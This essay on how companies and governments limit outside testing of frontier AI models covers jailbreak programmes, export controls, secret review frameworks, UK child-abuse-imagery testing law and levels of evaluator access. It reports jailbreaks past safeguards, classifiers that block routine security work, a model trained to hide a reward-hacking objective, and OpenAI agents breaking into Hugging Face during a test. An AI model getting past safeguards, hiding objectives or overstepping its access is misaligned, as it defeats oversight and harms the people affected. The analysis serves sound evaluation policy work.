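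Anthropic opened a narrower programme with HackerOne in the summer. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers can use it to submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5, meaning prompts that get past the model's safeguards against being used for hacking. However, a reporting channel does not by itself protect researchers' accounts while they are still looking for jailbreaks.

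Testers were still having accounts suspended in 2026, including investigators working for the American government. That spring, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, covertly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reports that the tests triggered refusals, removal of information and account suspensions, but that investigators still got usable information from each platform in less than 12 hours. Suspensions would presumably also fail to stop some determined criminals, while a student with one account and no government lawyers is easier to deter.

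### Safeguards that block security research

Security researchers also complained in 2026 that models refused to help with ordinary defensive work. Defenders look for the same software weaknesses as attackers, but in order to repair them. Fable 5's main defence against misuse is a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block dangerous requests. Anthropic deliberately set them to block some requests that were probably harmless, and many users complained that the safeguards were too broad. After a bypass came to light in June, the company added a classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more routine coding and debugging.

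These blocks can also distort an evaluation. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, Anthropic's system notifies the user and sends the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. A tester who measures hacking ability through an ordinary account will therefore get answers from both models, and has to separate them to measure Fable 5's ability.

Companies have responded with vetted access, in which they approve certain users for a model with fewer safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 uses the same underlying model as Fable 5 but has weaker restrictions, and Anthropic at first released it only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of organisations that use it to find and fix vulnerabilities. By November, according to the company's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply for Mythos 5.2. OpenAI had started Trusted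 Access for Cyber in February, which relies partly on checking users' identities.

Vetted access lets defenders work and can give evaluators the less restricted version they need for comparison. But the company still chooses the users, so the 2024 worry about favouritism remains. Permission to use a model to find flaws in other software is also different from permission to attack the model's own safeguards and publish the results.

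The companies have a strong case for some control. A classifier can assess a request but not the motive behind it, so if it exempted everyone who claimed to be a researcher, anyone could get around it by making that claim. Good faith can be hard to establish even afterwards. In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral announced that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and had reached salary records and internal messages. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026) reports that Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion, which exposed some customers' contact and account details but no model weights, source code or conversations. Anthropic accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its reporting programme, while Cathedral maintained that it had followed research standards.

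Cathedral had found a real weakness, and Anthropic could repair it. But Anthropic's customers had not agreed to let a startup see their details, and while Cathedral's agents were inside the systems, Anthropic had no obvious way to tell them from a thief's. The dispute is better evidence for setting clear rules in advance than for banning outside tests. It also involved a company's office systems, whereas a researcher who asks a chatbot forbidden questions from their own account doesn't normally expose private information such as salaries.

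### The June 2026 export controls

Governments have also become more involved in deciding who may test. In May 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that the agreements let the government evaluate models before and after release, and that CAISI had renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Officials wanted to understand the security implications of powerful models before they reached the market. The agreements gave one government more evidence but did not themselves exclude anyone else from testing.

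On June 2 an executive order set up a voluntary review in which companies would give the government models for up to 30 days before release. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. The government took a much more forceful step on June 12, when it sent Anthropic an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

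The case for the directive rests on what the models can do. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable has the same underlying model, so someone who got past its safeguards might gain the same abilities. A government that hears of a way past the safeguards can reasonably want to cut off access before investigating, because criminals could discover the same method in the meantime.

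The evidence for this emergency looks weaker. Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic then gave the exploit task to eight other models, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and all produced the same demonstration. This suggests that the bypass gave attackers little they did not already have, though the comparison comes from Anthropic, whose product the government had just suspended. A cybersecurity chief executive who had seen the research told *Fortune* that it was not geared toward offence (Ma, 2026). Two days after the directive, 54 security practitioners and vendors signed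 an open letter against it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models*.

Outsiders who wanted to check the dispute had been able to use Fable 5 for three days before they lost access. They regained it on July 1, after the government lifted the controls. The directive also barred some of Anthropic's own employees from the models they worked on. The British government was less affected. A minister told the House of Lords that the UK's AI Security Institute had been able to examine both models before release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

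The institute's work shows what a second tester can add. On June 9 Xander Davies, who leads its red team, wrote publicly that the team had made "substantial progress" toward a universal jailbreak, a method that removes a model's safeguards across a wide range of harmful tasks. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes Davies as writing that the team got harmful answers to single questions within a few hours and, after two more days, could sometimes get the model to carry out several harmful steps. On June 12 Anthropic wrote that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak. Both statements may have been true, but someone who read only Anthropic's would have been too confident in the safeguards.

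Other countries' institutes were in a weaker position. According to the head of South Korea's AI Safety Institute, delegates from several of them asked at a July meeting in Seoul for earlier information from the US government before it took such action again (Yoo, 2026, *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says*). Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that excluding foreign institutes weakens the evidence governments would need to handle a shared crisis, such as an AI-enabled financial crash. This seems right for risks that cross borders, but it doesn't settle whether a foreign institute should get a dangerous model on the first day.

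### The exclusion of the UK institute

On September 1, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 for approved partners only, without giving the UK institute access to test it before release. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of such tests, and that similar US organisations did get access. Anthropic did not publicly explain the decision. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had the model.

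Three weeks later, the exclusion seemed to be spreading. On September 22, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) describes a *Politico* report that the White House had asked both companies to keep the models from the institute until American testers had examined them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg. A senior US official said this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". Only weeks earlier, the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, so the policy may have been about who tested first.

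CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* reports that the administration wanted time to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. A model that is good at finding vulnerabilities may find some in government networks, and each additional organisation with access could leak the model or its findings. AI agents had also recently broken into real computer systems, including an Australian government health portal. These risks are a reasonable argument for a short delay, but a weaker one for denying an ally access until after release, when any customer can use the model and it is too late for the institute to help fix faults before release.

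In a letter quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, de Zoete wrote that the institute could still test a range of models that represented jumps in ability across the industry. The institute could also learn something about Mythos 5.1 by testing Mythos 5. But small updates can change a model's behaviour a good deal. Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, for example, reacted very differently to being told of a test. The British government could therefore have some confidence in its general picture of the technology, but less in any claim about Mythos 5.1.

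The British public depends on what the institute publishes. According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, the institute was the only non-American body given access to the first Mythos, and in less than a week it published a warning about the model's ability to hack critical infrastructure. The institute's openness has limits, though. When a member of parliament asked in January 2026 which companies had provided their latest models for testing, a minister replied that the government "does not give a running commentary", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

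The exclusion had ended by October, when the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* describes this as a reversal of US policy that Narayan had lobbied for. Asked whether the access would last, Narayan said a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

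Adan and colleagues count evaluators as fully in control of their resources only if a provider can't withdraw those resources at its discretion. The institute relies on voluntary agreements with American companies, and a request from the White House was apparently enough to interrupt them. The institute has more money than its American counterpart, so this dependence isn't due to a lack of funding.

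### A review framework that outsiders cannot read

The executive order of June 2 gave officials 60 days to write a framework defining which models the government reviews before release. In *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, Forlini (2026) reports that the White House showed a draft to Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies on August 4, and had no plans to publish it. The administration finalised the framework that month.

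Protect Democracy, an American nonprofit, sued for the documents (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The government responded in September with 132 pages that revealed little, according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. It later declined to hand over key documents despite an agreement with the nonprofit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

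Forlini could not establish whether the secrecy was for national security. Security concerns could plausibly justify at least some of it. Attackers could use a full list of tests to work out which abilities the government can't detect, and developers could use it to train their models to pass. But these risks come far more from publishing the test questions than from publishing the general rules. Officials could keep the questions secret and still publish which models they review, which dangers they test for, and what happens when a model fails.

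The secrecy reduces what people outside the government can conclude from a review. It need not reduce the government's own confidence, and may even protect that confidence if developers can't prepare for the tests. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, adds that the preview largely left out open-source developers. They therefore know less than their biggest competitors about the standard officials may apply to them.

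The public also gets fewer results because CAISI, now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. Two former officials told the news agency that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear officials could alter or suppress findings to suit the industry. Others think this link to the White House could bring the centre, which gets $10 million a year, more influence and money.

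### Relying on results that one cannot check

People often have good reason to believe test results that they can't check. Few patients could repeat a drug trial, but they can know that regulators examined it, and that a company that hid deaths would face severe penalties. How much a reassuring report should count depends on whether its source would have disclosed bad results.

The red team in the earlier example succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, so a failed campaign cuts the team's own odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. An outsider who hears only "we found nothing serious" must allow for the chance, h, that the team or its employer would have said this even after a successful attack. The likelihood ratio of the report is then (0.1 + 0.9h) / (0.9 + 0.1h).

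The table shows the effect on an outsider who starts at even odds. In the last column, two bodies see the same result, each decides independently whether to hide bad news, and both give a reassuring report. The percentages are only illustrative.

| Chance that a body would hide a bad result | Likelihood ratio of one reassuring report | Probability that the model is unsafe after one report | Probability after two reports |
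|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.11 | 10% | 10% |
| 20% | 0.30 | 23% | 13% |
| 50% | 0.58 | 37% | 26% |
| 100% | 1 | 50% | 50% |

Results held by one party can therefore justify confidence for an outsider, but usually less than for the party that holds them. If the outsider is sure that bad results would become public, the outsider can be as confident as the holder. If there is a 20% chance that they would not, a second body with the same results restores most of the lost confidence, even without running a new test. This benefit is a large part of what the world loses when a company or government shuts out the UK institute. It depends on the second body being willing to publish bad results when the first is not, and an institute that fears losing access may be less willing.

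A record of publishing unwelcome results is some evidence of honesty. The UK institute's warning about Mythos and its public account of breaking Fable's safeguards both count in its favour. Anthropic has also published bad news about its own models. By contrast, Anthropic reported in June that CAISI's researchers considered Fable's safeguards "extraordinarily strong". This is some evidence for the safeguards, because the centre could have contradicted the company, but a report from the centre describing its methods and failures would be stronger evidence.

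The public learns nothing from a testing body's total silence if the body would have been just as silent after a bad result. If people knew that the US government stopped every model that failed its review, they could still take a release as a sign that the model had passed. The June directive showed that the government was prepared to act. But the review is voluntary and its standards are secret, so the public can't tell whether a released model passed, failed on something officials thought minor, or was never reviewed.

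Secrecy weakens evidence of a failure less than it weakens evidence that testers found none. An outsider who receives a harmful prompt can send it to the model and see the result, which is roughly how Anthropic checked Amazon's report. An outsider may have to spend another month attacking a model to check that a month of attacks found nothing. The GAO withheld the prompts it had used to get past the four chatbots' safeguards, so the public can't check its results, but it could share the prompts with a company without revealing them to every would-be attacker. The GAO also agreed with Anthropic that it had run too few trials for statistical significance or for comparing the platforms. Its finding that each platform could provide usable information does not depend on a large number of trials.

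Outside auditors could also provide evidence that doesn't depend on trusting the developer alone. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that in December 2026 SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by the end of the month to monitor model safety. If auditors can publish bad findings without the company's consent, the public would have a reason to believe their good findings. An auditor who reports only to the company's board could make the board more confident, but would do little to reassure anyone else.

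## Content that is illegal to produce or hold

A company can exempt a researcher from its terms of service but not from criminal law. The laws against sexual images of children apply to an AI developer's staff as well as to outsiders, so they come closer than any other restriction to banning a test outright.

### A test that is lawful only if the model passes

In the UK, the Protection of Children Act 1978 makes it a crime to make an indecent photograph of a child. Since 1994 it has also covered "pseudo-photographs", which are images that appear to be photographs, however they were made. A lawyer quoted in Mondaq's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* says the law applies whether the image shows a real child or came from an AI system. Separate offences cover possession, and a 2009 law covers drawings and other images that do not look like photographs.

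If a developer's red team asks an image model for an illegal image and the model complies, someone on the team has probably committed a crime, and the company may hold a copy of the image in its logs. If the model refuses, the team has a null result but is still not clearly safe from prosecution, because English law also punishes attempts. The legal risk is greatest for developers with good reason to doubt their safeguards, who also most need the test.

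The 1978 Act protects someone who can prove that making an image was necessary to prevent, detect or investigate crime. A developer might rely on this defence, but only after being charged, and few companies would plan months of testing on that basis. In *Crime and Policing Bill*, a letter to another member of the House of Lords, the Home Office minister Hanson (2025) wrote that companies are "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk". "Significant legal risk" is probably the more accurate description, but either would stop most companies.

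### What developers did instead

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) helped shape the new British law. According to AISI's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, most companies had to rely on "indirect and imperfect methods". Developers can remove illegal images from the training data, test separately for the concepts that such images combine, and filter the model's output.

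To clean training data, developers compare it with lists of digital fingerprints of known abuse images. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such images online and has them removed, keeps a list of more than three million fingerprints. But these lists don't cover images that nobody has identified yet. In 2023, Stanford researchers confirmed about 1,000 abuse images in LAION-5B, a public collection of links to some five billion pictures that developers had used to train image models. Even removing every abuse image from the data would not guarantee that a model couldn't produce one, because image models can combine things they learned separately, such as when they draw an astronaut on a horse without having seen a picture of one.

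Testing by component concepts means lawfully checking whether a model can produce adult sexual content and how it depicts children in ordinary scenes. If the model can't produce sexual content at all, the developer has fairly good evidence that it can't produce abuse images either. If it can produce sexual content and can also depict children, the developer still doesn't know whether it would combine the two. The result may also no longer hold once the model's weights are public, since someone can retrain the model to add what was missing.

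An output filter checks each picture before the user sees it. A developer can run the filter on lawful pictures and count how many it wrongly blocks, but counting the abuse images it misses requires a set of real ones, which are illegal to hold without permission. A body with that permission could run the filter for the developer, though the developer would have to rely on that body's report. AISI lists reliable detection, in both training data and outputs, among the unsolved technical problems.

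A developer that used all these methods could reasonably believe that its model was safer than one without them. But it would not know how often a determined attacker would succeed against the finished product. Direct tests that found no failures would at least have put an upper limit on the failure rate for similar prompts.

### The British testing defence

On 12 November 2025 the government proposed amendments to its Crime and Policing Bill to allow direct tests. The bill already included a power to authorise testing for child abuse images. Hanson explained that the amendments extended this power to extreme pornography, to intimate images made or shared without consent, and to other kinds of child abuse material, such as advice on grooming.

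The bill became law on 29 April 2026. Under section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, ministers may create a defence for people they authorise to test whether a technology can produce prohibited material, or to investigate whether someone built or adapted it for that purpose. The defence can cover these offences, along with Scottish and Northern Irish equivalents for most of them:

- making, distributing or possessing indecent photographs of children, and possessing prohibited images of children that are not photographs
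- possessing a manual on abusing children
- publishing obscene material, or sending indecent messages over a public network
- possessing extreme pornography, including images of strangulation
- sharing intimate images, and creating fake ones of adults or asking someone else to
- making, possessing or supplying an AI tool designed to generate child abuse images

The last of these is a new offence with a maximum sentence of five years, and it was not yet in force in August 2026. It matters here because investigators may need to hold such a tool to examine it.

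Section 111 came into force on 29 June 2026, but it protects nobody until ministers make regulations under it, which both Houses of Parliament must first approve. Ministers do not appear to have made any by early December, so a British developer who runs the direct test today takes much the same legal risk as in November 2025.

#### Who may test, and on what terms

The UK government has named AI developers and charities such as the IWF as likely testers, and officials could also authorise staff in their own departments. AISI expects "a small number" of organisations to be authorised. Parliament will vote on the regulations but not on each authorisation, which the government regards as essentially a contractual or regulatory matter. The government wants to authorise new testers quickly because a delay could leave a gap in testing.

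The regulations may attach conditions to an authorisation, let ministers suspend or withdraw it, and charge testers for the cost of supervision. They may also make breaking the conditions a crime punishable by a fine. According to *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), a group of experts will help design safeguards against leaks and protections for the wellbeing of researchers, who may have to look at the images. These risks are good reasons for strict conditions. A leaked image does the same harm as any other, especially if it shows a real child's face.

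The delay has already affected one likely tester. In its May 2026 response to a government consultation, the IWF (2026) described finding chatbot pages that displayed abuse images of confirmed victims. The charity could report these images, but it could not test whether the chatbots had generated illegal images because this was beyond its "current legal remit".

#### The figures behind the change

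The government supported its announcement with IWF figures showing that reports of AI-generated abuse material rose from 199 in January to October 2024 to 426 in the same months of 2025. These reports are a poor measure of how much material offenders were making, because each refers to a web page, which may hold one image or many. The number of AI images and videos fell over the same period, from 6,459 to 5,560, although the number in the most severe legal category rose from 2,621 to 3,086.

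Later figures show growth more clearly. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. In the first half of 2026, the charity's analysts assessed 6,310 illegal AI images, more than in the whole of 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Strikes Back Against AI Child Abuse With Tough New Rules* (2026).

These counts are good evidence of a serious problem, but they don't identify the models responsible, so we can't tell from them how much of the problem testing would prevent. AISI expects offenders to keep misusing models after release, particularly models with public weights that they run on their own computers. Testing such a model before release could lead its developer to fix it or keep its weights private, whereas nobody can recall the copies after the weights are released.

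### Whether testing should be compulsory

Child protection charities welcomed the defence but objected that companies could ignore it. Rani Govender of the NSPCC said that testing "cannot be optional" and called for developers to have a duty to use the new provision, according to BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* (2025). IWF's *AI-generated child sexual abuse* (2026) calls for compulsory assessment before any AI system goes on sale.

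The charities have a strong point. A company that tests its product may find a fault that delays it, but if it doesn't test, it can truthfully report that it knows of none. A voluntary scheme will probably attract the more careful developers, whose models need scrutiny least.

But a general duty to test would be hard to combine with a short list of authorised testers. If every developer had to test its models directly, either many more companies would produce illegal images, or a few authorised bodies would have to test everyone's models. The second seems better for small developers, who could hand over a model and never handle the material, but the testing bodies would need enough staff to avoid delays. A duty would also do little to stop people who build image generators for abuse, since they already ignore the criminal law.

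When asked in January 2026 about making tests a legal requirement, the AI minister replied that "no option is off the table", according to Parallel Parliament. The 2026 Act gives ministers a possible way to do this, because it lets them extend duties in the Online Safety Act, including the duty to assess the risk of illegal content, to AI services. They must report their progress to Parliament by 31 December 2026 unless they have already put forward draft regulations.

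### The United States and the European Union

The American federal ban on child sexual abuse material covers computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from photographs of a real child. Someone charged with possession has a defence if they had fewer than three such images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police. That might help a person who came across an image by accident, but not a red team that sends a model thousands of prompts. The Justice Department's policy of not charging good-faith security researchers doesn't help either, because it applies only to the computer-misuse law.

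Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* reports that federal law does not protect companies or researchers who test models for this material, and raises the possibility of a safe harbour. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford who has co-written research on AI-generated abuse images, argues in the article that the United States should encourage companies to make their models as safe as they can, because tens of millions of people use them every day.

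Two bills in Congress address related problems. The Senate's PROACTIV AI Data Act would set up a voluntary framework for removing abuse images from training data, with limited liability for companies that take part, according to Congress.wiki's *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025* (2025). The Safe Cloud Storage Act passed its first chamber in May 2026, according to BillTrack50's *Safe Cloud Storage Act* (2025). Like the British defence, it would give immunity to a few approved organisations that meet security requirements, but it covers cloud companies that store abuse images as evidence for the police, not organisations that test models.

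A 2011 EU directive sets minimum criminal rules on child sexual abuse images, including realistic images of children who do not exist. The directive applies to conduct "without right", and its preamble allows member states to provide a defence for material with, for example, a medical or scientific purpose. Whether an AI test qualifies depends on national law, so the answer may differ for a company with laboratories in several countries. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out adversarial testing, but does not exempt them from the criminal law on abuse images. The European Commission proposed a replacement for the directive in 2024, partly to deal with AI. In March 2026 the IWF was still urging EU lawmakers to ban AI-generated abuse images and the tools that make them.

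### Nuclear secrets

Testing a model's knowledge of nuclear weapons raises a similar legal problem. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone produces it, even if that person has never worked for the government. So a private developer can't keep a set of correct answers to mark a model against. Its staff would recognise an abuse image, but without those answers they might not recognise a dangerous weapon design, because only a specialist with a security clearance can tell a sound design from a plausible mistake.

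Anthropic dealt with this by letting the government run the tests. From 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the American nuclear stockpile, tested Claude for nuclear risks, including in a top-secret computing environment. The agency then gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations from harmless ones, such as those about nuclear medicine or power stations. It wrote the list so that Anthropic's staff could lawfully use it.

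Anthropic used the list to build a classifier and tested it on several hundred artificial prompts. In results published in August 2025, the classifier caught 94.8% of the dangerous prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. It did less well on real conversations, where it wrongly flagged some discussions of news from the Middle East.

A miss rate of about one in twenty is high if an attacker can keep trying, but repeated attempts would probably trigger several flags, and Anthropic could close the account. The figure also depends on how closely the artificial prompts resembled those of a real weapons programme, which Anthropic's staff were in a poor position to judge.

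Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, made a different objection in *Wired*. If Claude's training data held no sensitive nuclear material, its failure to reveal any would not show that the government's questions were thorough. A positive control would help to answer this, but it would mean training a model on such material. The government could perhaps do that in a sealed laboratory, at some risk of creating what it wants to keep out of circulation.

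### What outsiders have to take on trust

Both governments' solutions exempt only a few named testers from the ban. This is a sensible way to get evidence that would otherwise not exist. It also weakens the claim that restrictions leave nobody with adequate grounds for confidence, because the permitted testers may have them. For example, the nuclear specialists may know more about Claude's weaknesses in their field than Anthropic does.

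The public has to trust the testers' reports more than usual, because outsiders can't directly check even a reported failure. Repeating a prompt that produced abuse images would be a crime, and a prompt that drew out nuclear secrets may itself be classified.

Authorised testers could still, without releasing any images, publish the model version, the number of attempts and successes, and how they chose their prompts. Section 111 does not require such disclosure or a public list of authorised testers, but ministers could make such disclosure a condition of authorisation.

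If governments authorised both a charity and the developer to run tests, the public could compare their reports. But each extra tester is another place from which illegal images could leak, so governments have a good reason to authorise only a few.

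## Restrictions on how deeply evaluators may look

A company that lets outsiders test its model still decides how much of it they see. It might let them send prompts but hide the model's reasoning, or show them the reasoning but no records of training. It might give them only a few days, and insist on reading their report before anyone else does. Readers need to know these terms to weigh an evaluator's findings.

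### Levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates three things a company can restrict: access to the model, information about it, and time.

Some evaluators get no access to the model before release. They have to test the product customers use, with its filters and usage limits, so by the time they find a danger, customers already have access to the model.

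Black-box access before release is more useful, especially if the company also supplies a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests. OpenAI gave roughly this kind of access to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, before METR reported on GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR (2026) says its access included the finished model, a "railfree" version and the raw chain of thought. The chain of thought can show whether a model that failed a task was unable to do it or was holding back.

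Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal values, such as log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each possible next word. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries. A tester who sees only text would need about 30,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A tester who can submit the answer and read the probability of each word can, without repeated sampling, multiply those probabilities to calculate how likely the answer is, but only for wordings the tester thinks of.

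With white-box access, the evaluator can also use gradients, which show how a small change to an input or a weight would change the output. An attacker can use them to find a harmful prompt instead of guessing. If the company allows it, the evaluator can also retrain the model. This is a powerful form of elicitation, which means drawing out an ability or behaviour that a system may have but does not show by default. A few hours of retraining may bring back an ability that the developer only trained the model to hide.

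Information about a company's testing helps evaluators decide where to look. If they learn that the company tested its safeguards only in English, they can spend their time on other languages. They can also judge the company's own results better if they know which version of the model it tested and how. Without this information, they may repeat the company's work and miss the same faults.

Evaluators have had anywhere from no time with a model before its release to more than 20 working days. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. With more time, evaluators can write tests for the particular model, fix their mistakes and rerun the tests. Deep access is of little use without enough time, since a team that receives a model's weights on Monday and must report on Thursday may not finish a single retraining experiment.

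### "Appropriate" access in the EU Code

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show they comply with the AI Act, calls for external evaluators to have "appropriate" access, information and time. It describes what is appropriate only in general terms, as best practice, the state of the art, or other more innovative processes. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels and match each to a phrase in the Code.

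| Level | Access to the model | Information | Phrase in the Code | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | Best practice | Minor updates, or new models that pose little systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | The state of the art | Releases with a significant jump in ability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | More innovative processes | Step-changes in ability, or release decisions that depend on the results |

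This is the researchers' reading of the Code, not a legal ruling, and they expect the standards to change. Oddly, it applies the term "best practice" to the least access. A company that gave evaluators only black-box access and a short fact sheet for its most powerful model could say it had followed best practice, even though the table would put such a model at AL2 or AL3. A regulator who adopted these levels would have to check that the level suited the model.

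The levels would also help readers interpret evaluations. A team working at AL1 has not tried retraining the model or searching with gradients, so if it finds nothing dangerous, a reader should expect more undiscovered faults than after the same result at AL3.

### Does more access change the findings?

Stephen Casper, a co-author of the taxonomy, and other colleagues had argued in 2024 that black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit. An auditor who can only send prompts learns how the model responds to those prompts and has to guess how it would respond to others. With access to the weights, the auditor can run stronger attacks, examine parts of the system separately and train the model further to reveal hidden capabilities. Documentation and training data help the auditor choose which attacks to try.

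A company could fairly reply that its customers don't have the weights, so an attack that needs them shows little about how easily customers could misuse the product through its ordinary interface. But that reply doesn't apply if a thief might steal the weights, or if the concern is what the model might do when working unsupervised. And an attack found with gradients may turn out to be ordinary text that any customer could type.

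The best-known evidence that access matters comes from an auditing game that Anthropic ran in 2025. Its researchers trained a model with the hidden objective of exploiting errors made by the automated judges that developers use in training. Four teams who did not know this then investigated the model. The three with access to its weights and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only send the model prompts through a software interface (API), did not. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites the game as a direct comparison of levels of access.

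The comparison is small, though. If access made no difference and exactly one team was bound to fail, there was still a one in four chance that it would be the team with the API. The successful teams had both the weights and the training data, so the result can't show how much each helped. The game does show that an objective can be hidden well enough for a competent team with API access to miss it.

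#### Trading access against data and computing power

Goyal and colleagues then varied access, data and computing power separately. For each of three auditing tasks, they trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as the auditor. Some probes were given only the audited model's answers. Others were also given its raw scores, and still others the activations in its hidden layers, starting with the layer nearest the output. The researchers then varied the number of queries each probe could use and the probe's size.

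The fairness task used 1,650 small classifiers. The probe had to estimate the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups of people, using between 4 and 100 queries per estimate. Extra queries and larger probes improved the estimates more than deeper access did, as expected, because the gap depends only on outputs that the auditor can already see. Raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 cuts the random error in an average of such outputs to about a fifth.

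Access to a model's hidden layers was decisive when the developer might be cheating. In this task, which used another 1,500 classifiers, a developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. A company could do this to make an unfair model look fair. Hidden layers near the input helped most in detecting the substitution, probably because they retain the most information about what the model received. An auditor who sees only the final answers, however many, may have nothing to compare them with.

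The last task was to detect lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model, mostly weights). The probes were trained on 100 to 3,000 queries per model. They needed access to one hidden layer, but further layers added little. More data and computing power helped modestly. On kinds of lies that the probes had not been trained on, more access did not always help, but larger probes still did better.

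More access does not always improve a particular method. A probe given more of a model's layers, for example, can learn features that identify only the lies in its training set. Human auditors are more likely to benefit because they can ignore what they don't need, but even they may use scarce days studying weights when a few thousand more queries would have answered the question.

The study's figures won't carry over directly to the largest models. The fairness classifiers had only five inputs each, and the researchers knew the right answer in every case, which real auditors don't. They also point out that other methods might do better with the same resources. Still, a company that wants to keep its weights private can reasonably offer extra queries to someone auditing for fairness. Extra queries are a poor substitute if the auditor needs to know whether the company is giving honest answers.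 A company willing to fake answers might also supply fake activations, which is a reason to examine the model on a computer the company doesn't control.

### Trade secrets, security and staff time

Companies have good reasons to hesitate to give this access. Log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and design that competitors would like to know. Many evaluators work for several companies and might carry know-how from one to another without meaning to.

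Some of the material is also dangerous. A model that never refuses would help criminals as well as evaluators, and someone who knew a safety filter's weak points could get past it. If the weights leaked, the company could not get them back. Company staff also have to set up accounts for every outside team, answer its questions and check what information it takes away, and the people who know most about a model are usually busy with its release.

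Charnock and colleagues think practices from other industries could deal with most of this. Evaluators could read documents in a supervised room, use temporary accounts that record what they open, and run some white-box tests through an interface that doesn't expose the weights. A company could appoint one person to work with the evaluators. Cryptographic tools might eventually let an outsider analyse a model without seeing it, but they are still too slow and awkward for routine large-scale use.

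These measures cost money, and a small developer may not have the staff for them, but they would let a company protect its secrets without keeping evaluators away from the evidence. The reasons for restricting access also support some restrictions better than others. For example, the risk of a leak is a good reason to make evaluators work on the company's laptops, but a weaker reason to let the company choose which questions they may ask.

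### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking ability. Two METR staff members and a researcher from the nonprofit Redwood Research then investigated the agents' behaviour while working at OpenAI's offices. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail.

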